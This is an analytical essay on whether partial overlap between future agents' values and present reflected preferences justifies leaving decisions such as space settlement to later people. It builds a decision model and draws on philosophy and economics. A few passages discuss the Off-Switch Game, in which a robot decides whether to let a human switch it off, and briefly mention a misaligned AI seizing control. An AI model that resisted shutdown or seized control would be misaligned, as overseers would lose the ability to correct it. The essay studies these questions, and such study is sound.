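# Does partial overlap between future and present preferences justify deferring decisions?

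## The question and the terms it needs

Deferring a moral decision means leaving it for later people to make. This is attractive because they may know more and may have thought for longer, but risky because they may want different things. They might decide exactly as a wiser version of the present generation would, or they might share none of its preferences. More plausibly, they will want some of what present people would want after careful reflection, along with other things. Philosophers and researchers who work on the long-term future disagree about how strong a reason this partial overlap gives for leaving an important decision to later people.

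The argument took shape in a discussion of space settlement. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) asked whether lowering the risk of human extinction does good on balance. Their answer depends heavily on what the survivors would do. They reason that futures in which humanity or its successors spread beyond Earth would hold so many more beings than Earth-bound ones that nearly everything at stake, good or bad, lies there. So it matters a great deal whether settling space would be good, and at present that is hard to tell. Their rough model extends today's world to other planets. The result is positive if the welfare of humans and animals is weighted by their number of neurons, because happy humans then make up most of the total. It is negative if welfare is weighted by the square root of that number, which gives relatively more weight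 to wild animals with small brains, many of whose lives may contain more suffering than anything else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have low confidence in other assumptions in the model, which could reverse the result again.

Present choices affect whether humanity settles the galaxy, though nobody today can order or forbid it. The most important of these choices is how hard to work against extinction. Someone who expects settlement to be bad may see little point in securing humanity's survival. A defender of deferring can reply that if settlement would be bad, our descendants can find that out and decide not to settle.

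### Whose preferences count

Present preferences are what people alive now want for the world, before further reflection. Reflected preferences are what the same people would want after an idealised process of learning and thinking. Future agents are whoever will hold the power to decide later. They may be human descendants, the successors of those descendants, or AI systems, and they will have preferences of their own.

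Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that people should aim to satisfy their reflected preferences, since most people would rather act on those than on the preferences they happen to have. The assumption doesn't specify how people should reflect. One person might want to become far more intelligent and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion before trusting the result. Another might want to keep their moral intuitions much as they are and only learn more facts, such as facts about the nature of consciousness.

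If reflected preferences set the standard, "overlap" has to mean the degree to which future agents' preferences about the world agree with the reflected preferences of present people, not with what those people want today. Suppose a planner gives no weight to the suffering of insects and would happily seed a new planet with them, but would come to see this as a grave wrong given better evidence about insect minds and time to think it over. Descendants who refuse to seed the planet disagree with her present view but do what she would want on reflection, so by the standard she accepts, she was right to leave the decision to them. Descendants who share her present indifference would agree with her current view but be wrong by that standard.

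So a disagreement between present people and their descendants is not by itself an argument against deferring. Improvement and value drift (a change of values that is no improvement by one's reflected preferences) look much the same from the present, because in both cases later people reject something that seems plainly right today. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that people at each stage of moral change tend to find their own values obviously correct, which they take as a reason to be less sure of one's values than feels natural.

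Not everyone accepts the standard itself. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that a person cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and has to actively create that self, often in the present. If so, what someone would want on reflection is partly a matter of choice, and future agents cannot simply discover it for them. The argument from overlap requires something reasonably definite for future agents to agree with.

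### From parallel to anti-parallel

Overlap concerns preferences about the world, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz call other-regarding. They contrast these with self-regarding preferences, which depend on what the agent expects to experience or gain. Parents have an other-regarding preference if they want their children to be happy even if the parents would never hear of it. Other-regarding preferences need not be kind. A soldier who wants the enemy dead out of pure hatred, with nothing to gain, has an other-regarding preference, while one who wants them dead in order to take their land has a self-regarding preference. Self-regarding preferences can also benefit others, as when both sides gain from a trade.

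The focus is on preferences about the world because the future may contain enormous numbers of animals or digital minds with no power of their own. How they fare will depend largely on what the powerful want for beings other than themselves. These preferences also have to make up a large enough share of everything future agents want. Otherwise, agents who agreed that settlement was wrong but stood to profit from it might settle anyway.

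Compared with the preferences present people would have on reflection, future agents' preferences can lie anywhere on a spectrum from parallel through orthogonal to anti-parallel. Suppose present people would, on reflection, want some class of beings, perhaps a kind of digital mind, to be free. Agents with parallel preferences want these beings to be free too, and agree just as fully about everything else. Agents with orthogonal preferences do not care about them either way, and care instead about things to which present people would be indifferent on reflection. Agents with anti-parallel preferences want them to be unfree for its own sake, and in general value exactly what present people would disvalue on reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate indifference with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no particular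 aversion to flourishing life, just as people have none to paperclips.

Agents with orthogonal preferences can still do harm, because the labels describe what agents want, which can be very different from what their actions cause. People who developed factory farming wanted cheap meat and did not want animals to suffer, but the animals still suffer.

Partial overlap lies between parallel and orthogonal preferences, and it can mean two different things. First, the successors themselves may have mixed aims. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine present people who care only about some good X, and successors who care equally about X, Y and Z. Second, the forecast may be mixed, as when there is an even chance that successors will agree completely with present people or be wholly indifferent to what they value. Both cases involve some overlap in expectation. But successors with mixed aims will all pursue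 X to some extent, while the mixed forecast leaves an even chance that they ignore it, so a person deciding whether to defer has good reason to care which case they face.

### Uncertainty, option value and irreversibility

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is right, or which one a person would hold after reflection. It differs from uncertainty about largely factual questions, such as whether wild animals on a settled planet would suffer more than they enjoy themselves. A person can be morally uncertain about whether preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness or other goods. People who believe it does hold a suffering-focused view. On stronger versions of this view, settlement can look bad even if the future has a far better balance of happiness to suffering than the present.

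The orthodox way to choose under uncertainty is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through Jackson's example of a doctor who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then A has an expected value of 90 and B and C each have 0, so she should prescribe A even though she knows it is not the best drug.

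Deferring can have something of this character. Successors who agree only in part will almost certainly not decide everything as reflected present people would. Leaving the decision to them may still be better than staking it on a present view that could be badly wrong. (It is a further question whether expected value works for uncertainty about morality itself, as opposed to facts about drugs. Philosophers have not settled how to extend the theory to that case, or whether one can.)

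Option value is the expected gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher, and also Henry, introduced a closely related concept in economics, quasi-option value, in 1974. The standard example is a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farmland. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives illustrative figures for this choice. Preserving the forest throughout brings 320 if it turns out to be very valuable, perhaps because of genetic information in its species, and 60 if it does not. Waiting for one period and then clearing it brings 140. An owner who waits learns how valuable the forest is before deciding whether to clear it, whereas clearing it at once rules out the 320. The gain from waiting depends on being able to learn something relevant in the meantime.

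Extinction is like clearing the forest, because it permanently rules out settling space, however good settlement would have been. Survivors can still go or stay, so survival looks like the cautious choice even to someone who suspects that settlement would be bad. But survival does not guarantee that the choice stays open. Settlement may be hard to reverse once it has begun, and other early decisions may lead to lock-in, a state in which a set of values or a course of events can no longer change. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, includes such decisions among the things that could leave later generations with a narrower range of futures to choose from.

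The important difference between the forest and space cases is whose values will guide the later decision. The forest owner who waits will judge by the same values, only with more information. Present people who defer on space settlement will be dead or changed, and someone else will judge. If those later agents have other aims, more information may serve only those aims. Option value in this wider sense can therefore be negative, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge, because agents with bad values may do more harm when they have more options.

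They avoid the problem by applying the term only to the option of not settling space. They think future agents who held back on moral grounds would be very unlikely to do so in just those cases where settlement would have been good. Even so, deferring creates value only if future agents will decide better than present people could, judged by present people's reflected preferences. Future agents might decide better because they have better values, understand better what settlement would be like, or are more willing and able to act on what they judge to be right.

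### The claim and its rivals

Future agents' preferences and our current ones are both imperfect stand-ins for our reflected preferences, meaning what we would want after reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that even if future agents' preferences overlap only modestly with our reflected ones, anyone who is very unsure of their moral views has reason to think that "we would often prefer future agents' preferences over our current, unreflected preferences". Such a person has to admit that their current views may be a poor match for what they would want on reflection, so future agents' preferences could be a better guide even if they don't match closely.

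The claim is worded cautiously, and "often" is an important qualifier. The authors do not quantify how much overlap is enough or how much uncertainty counts as high, and they say that it is difficult to estimate how much overlap to expect. The claim also does not depend on future agents knowing more about the universe. Their greater knowledge would be an additional reason to defer, provided that their preferences overlap somewhat with present ones.

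In their 2018 abstract, Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the option value argument for preventing extinction "weak". They explain in the essay that most of the expected harm probably lies in futures whose agents would not use the option well. In their model, the option of not settling space was worth 0.07, in arbitrary units, when the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9.

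Other writers put more trust in later agents. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger, would hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay on AI alignment, makes a related claim that permanently fixing today's morals would leave most people worse off by their own standards.

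The opposing view is that overlap is missing where it would help most. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that if humanity is on track to create suffering on an astronomical scale, things are already going wrong, so nobody can count on the agents of that future to prevent it. The paper recommends putting some effort into averting the worst outcomes in advance, and explicitly recommends that people not consider raising the risk of extinction.

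The remaining position is to act on one's own values now. It suits people who expect reflection to change their moral views little, and people whose views after reflection would be so unusual that even thoughtful, altruistic descendants would sometimes do the opposite of what these people would want.

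## How overlap and moral uncertainty set the size of the reason

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give no rule for weighing overlap against moral uncertainty, but a simple model can provide one. This illustrative model does not come from their essay or any other work in this debate, though its parts are standard in decision theory. The exact numbers matter less than how they change with overlap and uncertainty.

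### A yes-or-no model

Suppose a planner can decide now whether to go ahead with a project, such as settling space, or leave the decision to future agents. Going ahead is worth V by the preferences she would have after reflection, and refusing is worth 0. She doesn't know V because she is unsure of some of the facts and of what those preferences would be.

Her beliefs about V follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is her present lean, which is positive if she is inclined to go ahead and negative if she is inclined to refuse. The standard deviation measures her uncertainty. If μ is 5 and σ is 10, she thinks going ahead is probably good but sees a 31% chance that it is bad.

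Future agents will put their own value, W, on the project and go ahead if W is positive. As far as the planner can tell, W has the same mean and spread as V, and its correlation with V is ρ, which represents the overlap. If ρ is 1, future agents have parallel preferences and decide exactly as she would on reflection. If ρ is 0, their preferences are orthogonal and she learns nothing about V from their decision. As ρ falls from 0 towards −1, their preferences get closer to anti-parallel.

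If she decides now, she goes ahead when μ is positive, which is worth μ on average, and otherwise refuses and gets 0. Deciding now is therefore worth max(μ, 0).

If she defers, she gets V whenever W is positive and 0 whenever it is not. To find the average, start with what W would tell her about V. For two normal quantities with the same mean and spread and a correlation of ρ:

Average V, given W = μ + ρ(W − μ)

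So if future agents value the project at 10 above the mean, she should expect V to be 3 above the mean when ρ is 0.3, and 10 above it when ρ is 1.

Now count only the cases in which they go ahead. Let m stand for μ/σ, her lean measured in standard deviations. Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below m, and φ(m) is the height of the standard bell curve at m. Future agents go ahead with probability Φ(m), so the first term, μ, contributes μΦ(m). The second term requires the average of W − μ, counted as zero whenever they refuse. In units of σ, this is the integral of zφ(z) from −m upwards. Since zφ(z) is the derivative of −φ(z), the integral equals φ(m), and the second term contributes ρσφ(m). Together:

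Value of deferring = μΦ(m) + ρσφ(m)

Subtracting the value of deciding now, and taking σ outside the brackets, leaves:

Gain from deferring = σ[mΦ(m) + ρφ(m) − max(m, 0)]

The same formula is easier to interpret in another form:

Gain from deferring = ρσφ(m) − |μ| × (probability that future agents overrule the lean)

The subtracted part is what she would lose if future agents overruled her at random. The added part, the only one in which overlap appears, is what she gains because they overrule her more often when she is wrong.

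With full overlap, the formula gives what economists call the expected value of perfect information, which is how much it would be worth to know the truth before choosing. *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in Two-Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2022) gives the standard version for two options, extends it to three, and applies it to a trial of three inhaler treatments for chronic lung disease. When a year of healthy life was valued at $50,000, the single inhaler looked best, but it came out best in only 80% of resampled versions of the data. Removing the remaining doubt would have been worth about $1,000 per patient. Successors with fully parallel preferences would give the planner the same benefit, except that they would act on the information themselves.

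*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is also a close precedent for partial overlap. It studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. When the robot's uncertainty is normally distributed, its gain from waiting has the same two parts, a benefit that depends on how well the human's choice tracks the true value and a loss equal to |μ| times the chance of being overruled. If the planner takes the robot's place and future agents who go by W take the human's, the two formulas are identical.

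Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has quite good information about what it ought to do and the toddler is a poor judge. In terms of the planner's problem, the car has a strong lean and the toddler's choices overlap little with what is good for the toddler.

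### With no lean, any overlap is enough

Suppose the planner has no lean at all, so that μ and m are both 0. Future agents then have no lean of hers to overrule, and the formula reduces to:

Gain from deferring = ρσφ(0) ≈ 0.4ρσ

The gain from deferring is proportional to both overlap and uncertainty, so it is zero if either is zero. Any positive overlap makes deferring the better choice. If σ is 10, an overlap of 0.1 brings a gain of 0.4 and full overlap brings about 4. On this assumption Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim holds in its strongest form, because a planner with no lean would gain 0 on average by acting on her own view, the same as by tossing a coin. Future agents need only do better than the coin, and with an overlap of 0.3 they would make the choice she wants in about 60% of cases.

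In this special case, ρ is also the share of the possible benefit that she gets. Psychologists who study selection tests found the same relationship when they compared the gain from choosing candidates by a test with the gain from choosing them by their later performance. Brogden (1949), in *A new coefficient*, recalled his earlier result that the correlation between test scores and performance can directly measure the ratio of the first gain to the second. The result requires test scores and performance to have similarly shaped distributions and a linear relationship, which the planner's model also assumes.

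The correlation between future agents' values and the planner's can be much higher than the share of values they have in common. Suppose again that present people care only about X, while their successors care equally about X, Y and Z. Suppose also that the three goods vary independently and equally, and that the successors know exactly how the project would affect each. The correlation between X and the sum of all three is then 1/√3, or about 0.58. Only a third of what the successors care about is X, but with no lean, letting them decide secures 58% of the gain that full overlap would bring. A correlation of 0.3 would correspond to successors who care about ten or eleven such goods, only one of which matters to the planner. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the example to make a similar point, that successors with vastly more knowledge might bring about more X than present people would, even while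 pursuing Y and Z.

The arithmetic assumes that the goods are independent. If pursuing Y tended to destroy X, the correlation could fall to zero or below, even though X made up a third of what the successors wanted.

### With a lean, overlap has to pass a threshold

Most people who face a weighty decision lean one way, so suppose the planner leans towards going ahead. Deferring then makes a difference only if future agents refuse, since otherwise they do what she would have done anyway. So she can ask what she would think if she learned that they were going to refuse. She should defer if this would lead her to expect that going ahead is bad, and decide now if she would still expect it to be good.

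This test is equivalent to the formula. The gain is positive only if ρ is greater than |m|(1 − Φ(|m|))/φ(m), and the threshold rises with the strength of the lean. Because Φ(|m|) is also the planner's probability that her lean is right, the threshold can be set beside her confidence:

| Lean, in standard deviations | Confidence that the lean is right | Overlap needed | Gain if overlap is full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
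| 0 | 50% | anything above 0 | 0.40σ |
| 0.25 | 60% | 0.26 | 0.29σ |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.44 | 0.20σ |
| 1 | 84% | 0.66 | 0.08σ |
| 2 | 98% | 0.84 | 0.01σ |

These thresholds are demanding. An overlap of 0.3 justifies deferring only to a planner who is less than about 62% confident. Someone who is 84% confident needs more than twice as much overlap, and even with full overlap she would gain only a fifth as much from deferring as someone with the same σ and no lean. Modest overlap is therefore enough only if "a high degree of moral uncertainty" means close to even odds on the decision itself. A person can be unsure which moral theory is right and still be far from even odds, because the theories she finds plausible may all favour the same choice.

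Greater moral uncertainty can make deferring worthwhile even if the planner's lean and the overlap stay the same. Suppose the lean is 5 and the overlap is 0.3. If the planner's uncertainty, σ, is 10, future agents refuse in 31% of cases. Going ahead in those cases would still have been worth about 1.6 on average, so deferring loses about 0.5 overall. If σ is 20, they refuse in 40% of cases. Going ahead in those cases would have been worth about −0.8 on average, so deferring gains about 0.3 overall. The break-even point is a σ of about 17.

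For a planner with the same lean of 5 who starts out nearly certain, though, a little more uncertainty makes deferring slightly worse. In the model, a wider spread for V also means a wider spread for W, so future agents begin to overrule her more often before their refusals are informative enough to be worth having. Further uncertainty starts to favour deferring only once σ passes about 8. The overlap she needs, by contrast, falls steadily as her uncertainty rises.

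*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports a related result for the robot and the human. If the human is fully rational, the robot always defers. If the human makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it is uncertain what the human wants. The planner's case shows why this uncertainty is not sufficient for deferring.

The thresholds don't depend on the bell curve. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, describe a simpler game in which Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get 0. The average is 2, so on her own she always opens it. She could leave the choice to Bob, who knows one of the two numbers that are not in the box but wants something different. Opening is worth either 4 more to him than to her or 3 less, with equal probability. There are twelve equally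 likely cases, and over all of them Alice averages about 1.92 if Bob decides. That is slightly worse than the 2 she gets by always opening, so she should not delegate. (Their own total leaves out two of the cases that favour Bob, but the verdict is the same.)

If each number in the box is lowered by 2, a change that is not in the paper, the box holds −7, 1 or 6. Opening it is then worth 0 on average, so Alice no longer has a lean. Bob makes the same choice as before in all twelve cases, but Alice now averages about 0.58 if he decides and 0 if she does, so she should delegate. Bob knows as much as before and disagrees with her just as much, so the change in what she should do comes from losing her lean.

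The threshold approaches 1 as the lean grows, so unless overlap is full, a strong enough lean makes deferring a mistake. Someone prepared to defer on every yes-or-no question, whatever her lean, would therefore need full overlap. Herrmann and colleagues prove more generally that someone who would delegate every decision to another agent must, on learning that agent's beliefs and values, come to share its preferences between the available acts. They build on *Deference done better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021), which defines deferring to someone's opinions as preferring to make any decision with those opinions instead of one's own. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim is much weaker because it is qualified by "often".

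Deferring gains information but also gives up the decision. If the planner could hear the future agents' verdict and then choose for herself, she could not end up worse off, because she could ignore a refusal that didn't change her mind. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that a better-informed adviser never makes people worse off if they keep the choice, but can if they have to delegate it. It also shows that greater misalignment never raises the payoff from delegating and may lower it. Present people cannot consult their distant descendants, so their situation is closer to the one in which people must delegate.

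### Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's option value of 0.07, for a 90% interval from −0.9 to 0.9, can be roughly translated into the terms used here.

The interval is centred on 0, which suggests no lean either way. If the distribution is normal, a 90% interval extends about 1.64 standard deviations either side of the mean, so σ is about 0.55. With full overlap, the gain would be 0.4 × 0.55, or about 0.22. Their figure of 0.07 is a little under a third of that, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.3.

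The 0.3 is better understood as an estimate of the overlap between future decisions and reflected preferences than as an estimate of how much future values will resemble ours. Even agents with good values might misjudge settlement, fail to act on their values, or coordinate too poorly to stop everyone from settling. Any of these failures would weaken the link between what is best and what they do, so overlap in preferences alone could be higher than 0.3.

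The translation also shows how much the result depends on the planner having no lean. With the same σ and an overlap of 0.32, a planner who leaned by half a standard deviation in either direction and could settle the matter herself would lose about 0.02 by deferring, rather than gaining the small amount of 0.07.

### Which uncertainty counts

So far σ has covered every reason for doubt about whether going ahead would be good, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that not all of these reasons support deferring. A person might be unsure about settlement because she doesn't know whether she would, on reflection, hold a strongly suffering-focused view. If she is optimistic about future agents, she can expect them to be better informed about which view to take, so letting them decide has a lot of option value. But she might instead be unsure because future agents may well not be altruistic. Deferring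 to those agents does not resolve that doubt, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that deferring then has no option value.

They illustrate the difference with invented numbers. There is an even chance that the planner's reflected view would be suffering-focused (they say "disvalue-focused") and an even chance that it would be a balanced view, which also values the creation of good things. There is also an even chance that the future will belong to good agents, who have exactly her reflected preferences, and an even chance that it will belong to indifferent ones. If settlement goes ahead, its value in each case is:

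| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suffering-focused view | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If future agents can decline to settle, only one number changes. Good agents with a suffering-focused view refuse, so the −10 becomes 0.

Suppose first that the planner knows the agents will be good and is unsure only about values. Going ahead regardless is worth 45 on average. Leaving the decision to the agents is worth 50, a gain of 5, because they refuse if the suffering-focused view turns out to be right.

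Suppose she knows the balanced view is right and is unsure only about the agents. Going ahead and deferring are both worth 47.5 on average, because good agents settle, as she wants, and indifferent agents settle too, although she would rather they didn't. If she instead knows the suffering-focused view is right, she would refuse now if she could, which is worth 0. Deferring is worth −50, because the indifferent agents settle anyway. Her doubt about the agents is large in both cases, but deferring gains her nothing in the first and loses her 50 in the second.

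When both doubts are present, the ability to refuse raises the average value of the future from −3.75 to −1.25, so the option value in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's sense is 2.5. A planner who could rule out settlement now would still prefer to do so, since that is worth 0. Option value can therefore be positive even when deferring is worse than deciding now, because it only compares a future in which agents can refuse with one in which they cannot.

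The correlation model gives the same result once σ is split into its sources. Suppose there is no lean, the planner's doubt about values alone gives a σ of 10, and the overlap is 0.6. The gain from deferring is then about 2.4. Now add an equally large, independent doubt about how kindly future agents would treat powerless beings, and suppose their kindness has no bearing on whether they go ahead with settlement. The total σ rises to about 14, but the correlation between V and W falls to about 0.42, because the future agents' verdict provides no information about the new doubt. The product of σ and the correlation is still 6, so the gain is still 2.4. If the planner used the larger σ but kept the overlap at 0.6, she would wrongly estimate the gain at about 3.4.

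So the "moral uncertainty" in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim has to be uncertainty that we can expect future agents to resolve roughly as reflection would. Factual uncertainty can also count, provided future agents care about the answer.

### What the model leaves out

The analysis depends heavily on the assumption that V and W have the same mean, which implies that future agents are no more inclined to go ahead than the planner is. They could well be more inclined to settle space, since Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that refusing might mean acting against strong economic incentives. Suppose the planner leans against settlement by half a standard deviation and future agents lean towards it by the same amount. Deferring then beats refusing now only if the correlation is above 0.98. Two groups can respond to moral considerations in almost the same way and still reach opposite decisions because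 their average leanings differ, and ρ doesn't measure that difference.

The model also assumes the same overlap, ρ, in every future. This is harmless if the stakes are the same in every future, because the gain is linear in ρ. An even chance of full overlap or none is then worth as much as a certain overlap of 0.5, so it would not matter whether successors partly share present aims or we are unsure whether they share them at all. The assumption would matter a great deal if overlap were lowest in the futures with the highest stakes.

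The straight line is an assumption, since partly shared values might secure much less, or much more, than a proportionate share of what the planner cares about. She must also be able to place the verdicts of different moral views on a single scale, or μ and σ have no clear meaning. The model assumes that delay has no downside and that she can bind the future to either answer, though nobody today can do that for settlement. It also lets her hand over only the whole decision or none of it, though she might be able to rule out the worst outcomes first and leave the rest to future agents.

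## The case for deferring on partial overlap

One argument for deferring is that later agents might serve the preferences we would have on reflection better than we can. Some supporters add that what later agents want deserves respect whether or not it matches what we would want. These arguments fail under different conditions, so they are worth assessing separately.

### Three ways to decide better

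Brauner and Grosse-Holz give separate reasons to think future agents might have better values, understand settlement better, or act more reliably on their moral judgements.

Their argument about values begins with the fact that we find many of our ancestors' moral views repugnant, and our ancestors would have felt the same about ours. There is no reason to think that moral change has stopped. But random drift would produce the same mutual disgust, so the argument depends more on how well future agents will be able to reflect. They will probably be more intelligent and rational than we are, with more time and resources for deliberation and more philosophy to build on. They may also have new kinds of evidence. Machines that reproduce experiences might show them what life is like for other beings, which a planner who gives no weight to insects doesn't know. This helps only if future agents care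 about moral reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz take seriously the possibility that they won't, because a misaligned AI system has taken control or because human values have drifted in no particular direction.

Our descendants may also understand more than we do, since science, education and forecasting have improved and may go on improving. For example, we don't know whether the universe already contains beings or things that we would care about if we knew of them. If it contains a lot of suffering that a benevolent civilisation could relieve, that is a reason to go into space. Descendants who found no such suffering could still decide to stay at home, whereas we have to act without knowing.

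The third respect is partly about will. People often know what is right and don't do it, and refusing to settle space would take willpower, given the economic incentives to go. It would also take coordination, because unless one body governs everyone, a single group could start settling on its own. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are fairly hopeful about coordination in general, because avoiding extinction probably requires a lot of it, so a civilisation that survives long enough to settle space has probably become good at it. This is some evidence that such a civilisation could coordinate to hold back, but cooperating against a danger that threatens everyone is easier than cooperating to forgo a profit.

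They think future agents will probably surpass us in understanding, rationality and coordination. They expect better values and less selfishness only in some futures, though perhaps a considerable fraction.

### Why holding back takes all of them

Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that future agents must surpass us in at least one of these respects to make better decisions, but must pass a threshold in all of them to refrain from settling space, and that this threshold may be quite high. These claims are compatible because progress in one respect can improve decisions on average without being enough to prevent settlement. Option value in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's sense comes entirely from a refusal to settle. Settlement goes ahead unless future agents care about the beings who would suffer, foresee that they would suffer, are prepared to give up the gains, and stop anyone who isn't.

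Suppose future agents have a 70% chance of passing each of three thresholds. If the chances are independent, they have only a 34% chance of passing all three. Raising one of the chances to 90% increases that to just 44%. The chances probably aren't independent, since a civilisation that thinks carefully about ethics may also be better at science and cooperation. That would make passing all three more likely, but never more likely than passing the hardest one. A civilisation that improved a little in every respect but still fell short of the thresholds would settle space just as an unimproved one would.

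The requirement arises because settlement happens unless someone prevents it. If instead nobody could leave without everyone's agreement, selfishness, ignorance or poor coordination could each be enough to keep humanity on Earth, and deferring would risk losing good settlements instead of permitting bad ones. So anyone deciding whether to defer has to consider what will happen if future agents handle the decision badly.

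### Successors who want X, Y and Z

The example of successors who care equally about X, Y and Z, when we care only about X, also shows how much more effective successors must be to make up for partial overlap. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give no figures, but suppose that we would devote all the available resources to X, and that each unit of resources would yield one unit of X. Our successors would divide the same resources equally among their three aims, so only a third would go to X. If they are k times as effective as we are at producing X, they would get k/3 units of X for every unit of total resources. Deferring therefore yields more X if k is greater than 3. Successors who gave X only a tenth of their resources would have to be more than ten times as effective as we are.

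Agents with centuries more science could plausibly be three times as effective as we are, but this supports deferring only if their advantage depends on our leaving the decision to them. If we could commit future resources to X now, our successors would use their better technology to carry out the commitment, and all of those resources would serve X. Deferring would then lose two thirds of the X we could have had. Only the part of their advantage that comes from choosing later, such as knowing which projects will actually produce X, counts in favour of deferring.

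Moral uncertainty reduces how effective our successors must be for deferring to be worthwhile. The figure of 3 is based on the assumption that we already know X is what we would want on reflection. If there is an even chance that what we would pursue now is worthless by our reflected preferences, each unit of resources we use now produces only half a unit of value on average. Successors who have identified X correctly then need to be only 1.5 times as effective as we are.

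Side effects further raise how effective our successors have to be. If each unit of resources spent on Y or Z destroys a quarter as much X as a unit spent on X creates, half of the X that our successors produce is lost, and they have to be more than six times as effective as we are. If the ratio is half instead of a quarter, the losses cancel out the gains, and greater ability doesn't help because it increases both equally.

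### Keeping the choice open

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill have given stronger option-value arguments than Brauner and Grosse-Holz have. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom says that we may be badly confused about what is worth wanting, and may not even be able to imagine the best outcomes. He concludes that there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer the future towards it. MacAskill's doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), relies on the fact that humanity can still end its existence if it later finds that existence to be bad, but nobody can undo extinction.

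Bostrom's argument includes every good use that a wiser humanity might make of its powers, even uses nobody has thought of yet, and not just the option of refusing to settle. Brauner and Grosse-Holz define option value more narrowly. They leave these uses out because their other estimates of how good the future will be already count the general ability to learn and adapt. Their low estimate of option value is therefore no evidence against Bostrom's claim.

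Both philosophers' arguments still depend on future people using the option well. Bostrom recommends aiming for a future humanity that has great powers and is inclined to use them wisely. Survival secures only the powers, and critics have attacked this point premise by premise.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also compare our descendants with whoever might replace them, which makes modest overlap look better. If humanity died out, extraterrestrials or another intelligent species that evolved on Earth might settle the space our descendants would have settled. Our reflected preferences probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants are likely to share more of them than these others would. By our standards, then, our descendants only need to be better judges than the alternatives.

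They make the point with an imaginary pessimist, Ana, who thinks that settlement by our descendants would be bad on balance. To add some figures, say that it would create 40 units of value and 60 of disvalue, a net of −20. Another civilisation would create the same combined total but half the ratio of value to disvalue, so 25 units of value and 75 of disvalue, a net of −50. If there is an even chance that such a civilisation would appear after human extinction, then extinction is worth −25 on average. That is worse than −20, so even Ana should prefer human survival.

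The result depends on the assumptions. If the other civilisation created only half as much of anything Ana cares about, extinction would be worth −12.5 and she would prefer it to settlement by our descendants. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that space settled by agents with very alien values might often look nearly neutral to us. They report that several readers of an early draft expected their reflected preferences not to depend on anything specifically human. Those readers have less reason to favour our descendants over another species.

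### Reasons that go beyond agreement

Someone might defer to future agents even without expecting them to agree with us. In *Against moral advocacy*, Paul Christiano (2013) discusses attempts to change society's long-term values, for instance by making people care more about animals or their ancestors, in the hope of influencing how future people use their resources. He finds it far-fetched that this would work, but his main objection is that success wouldn't be particularly desirable. His subject is advocacy, but settling a question now against the wishes of later people has a similar effect, because both direct the future's resources towards present people's ends.

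Christiano's optimism about the future relies on overlap. In *Why might the future be good?*, a post from the same year, he describes two stories people tell. In one, future people want good lives for themselves and bargain their way to a world that is good to live in. In the other, some future people are altruists with values broadly like his own, and they use their influence to make the world better. The first story doesn't require altruism, but it does require his values to roughly match everyone's combined preferences. It also barely covers beings who have no part in the bargaining, such as farmed animals.

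Some of his other reasons depend less on agreement. *Considerations for growing the pie*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes several of them while discussing whether altruists should try to increase the total resources available for everyone's aims or their own side's share.

One reason to defer is cooperation. Suppose two groups with different aims each have 5 units of resources. Each can either add 4 units to the total, which the two share equally, or take 3 units from the other. If both add, each ends up with 9. If both take, the transfers cancel out and each still has 5. If only one takes, it ends up with 10 and the other with 4. Each group does better by taking, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither takes. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Christiano thinks the case for cooperating in it is stronger than simple accounts of decision theory suggest. He asks whether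 you should betray a perfect copy of yourself created some seconds ago, and how many seconds would have to pass before you should. Thinking about such cases has led him to say that he would often cooperate without a realistic hope of getting anything back. He suspects that the same reasoning applies to groups, perhaps even more strongly.

This matters for deferring because people usually cooperate in the expectation that the other side will reward them for it or punish them for refusing, and people who live long after our deaths can do neither to us. That leaves Christiano's appeal to a veil of ignorance, behind which nobody knows whose side they will be on. People who didn't know which generation they belonged to might well want each generation to leave the big moral questions open for the next, though probably not a question on which the next generation was likely to do something terrible.

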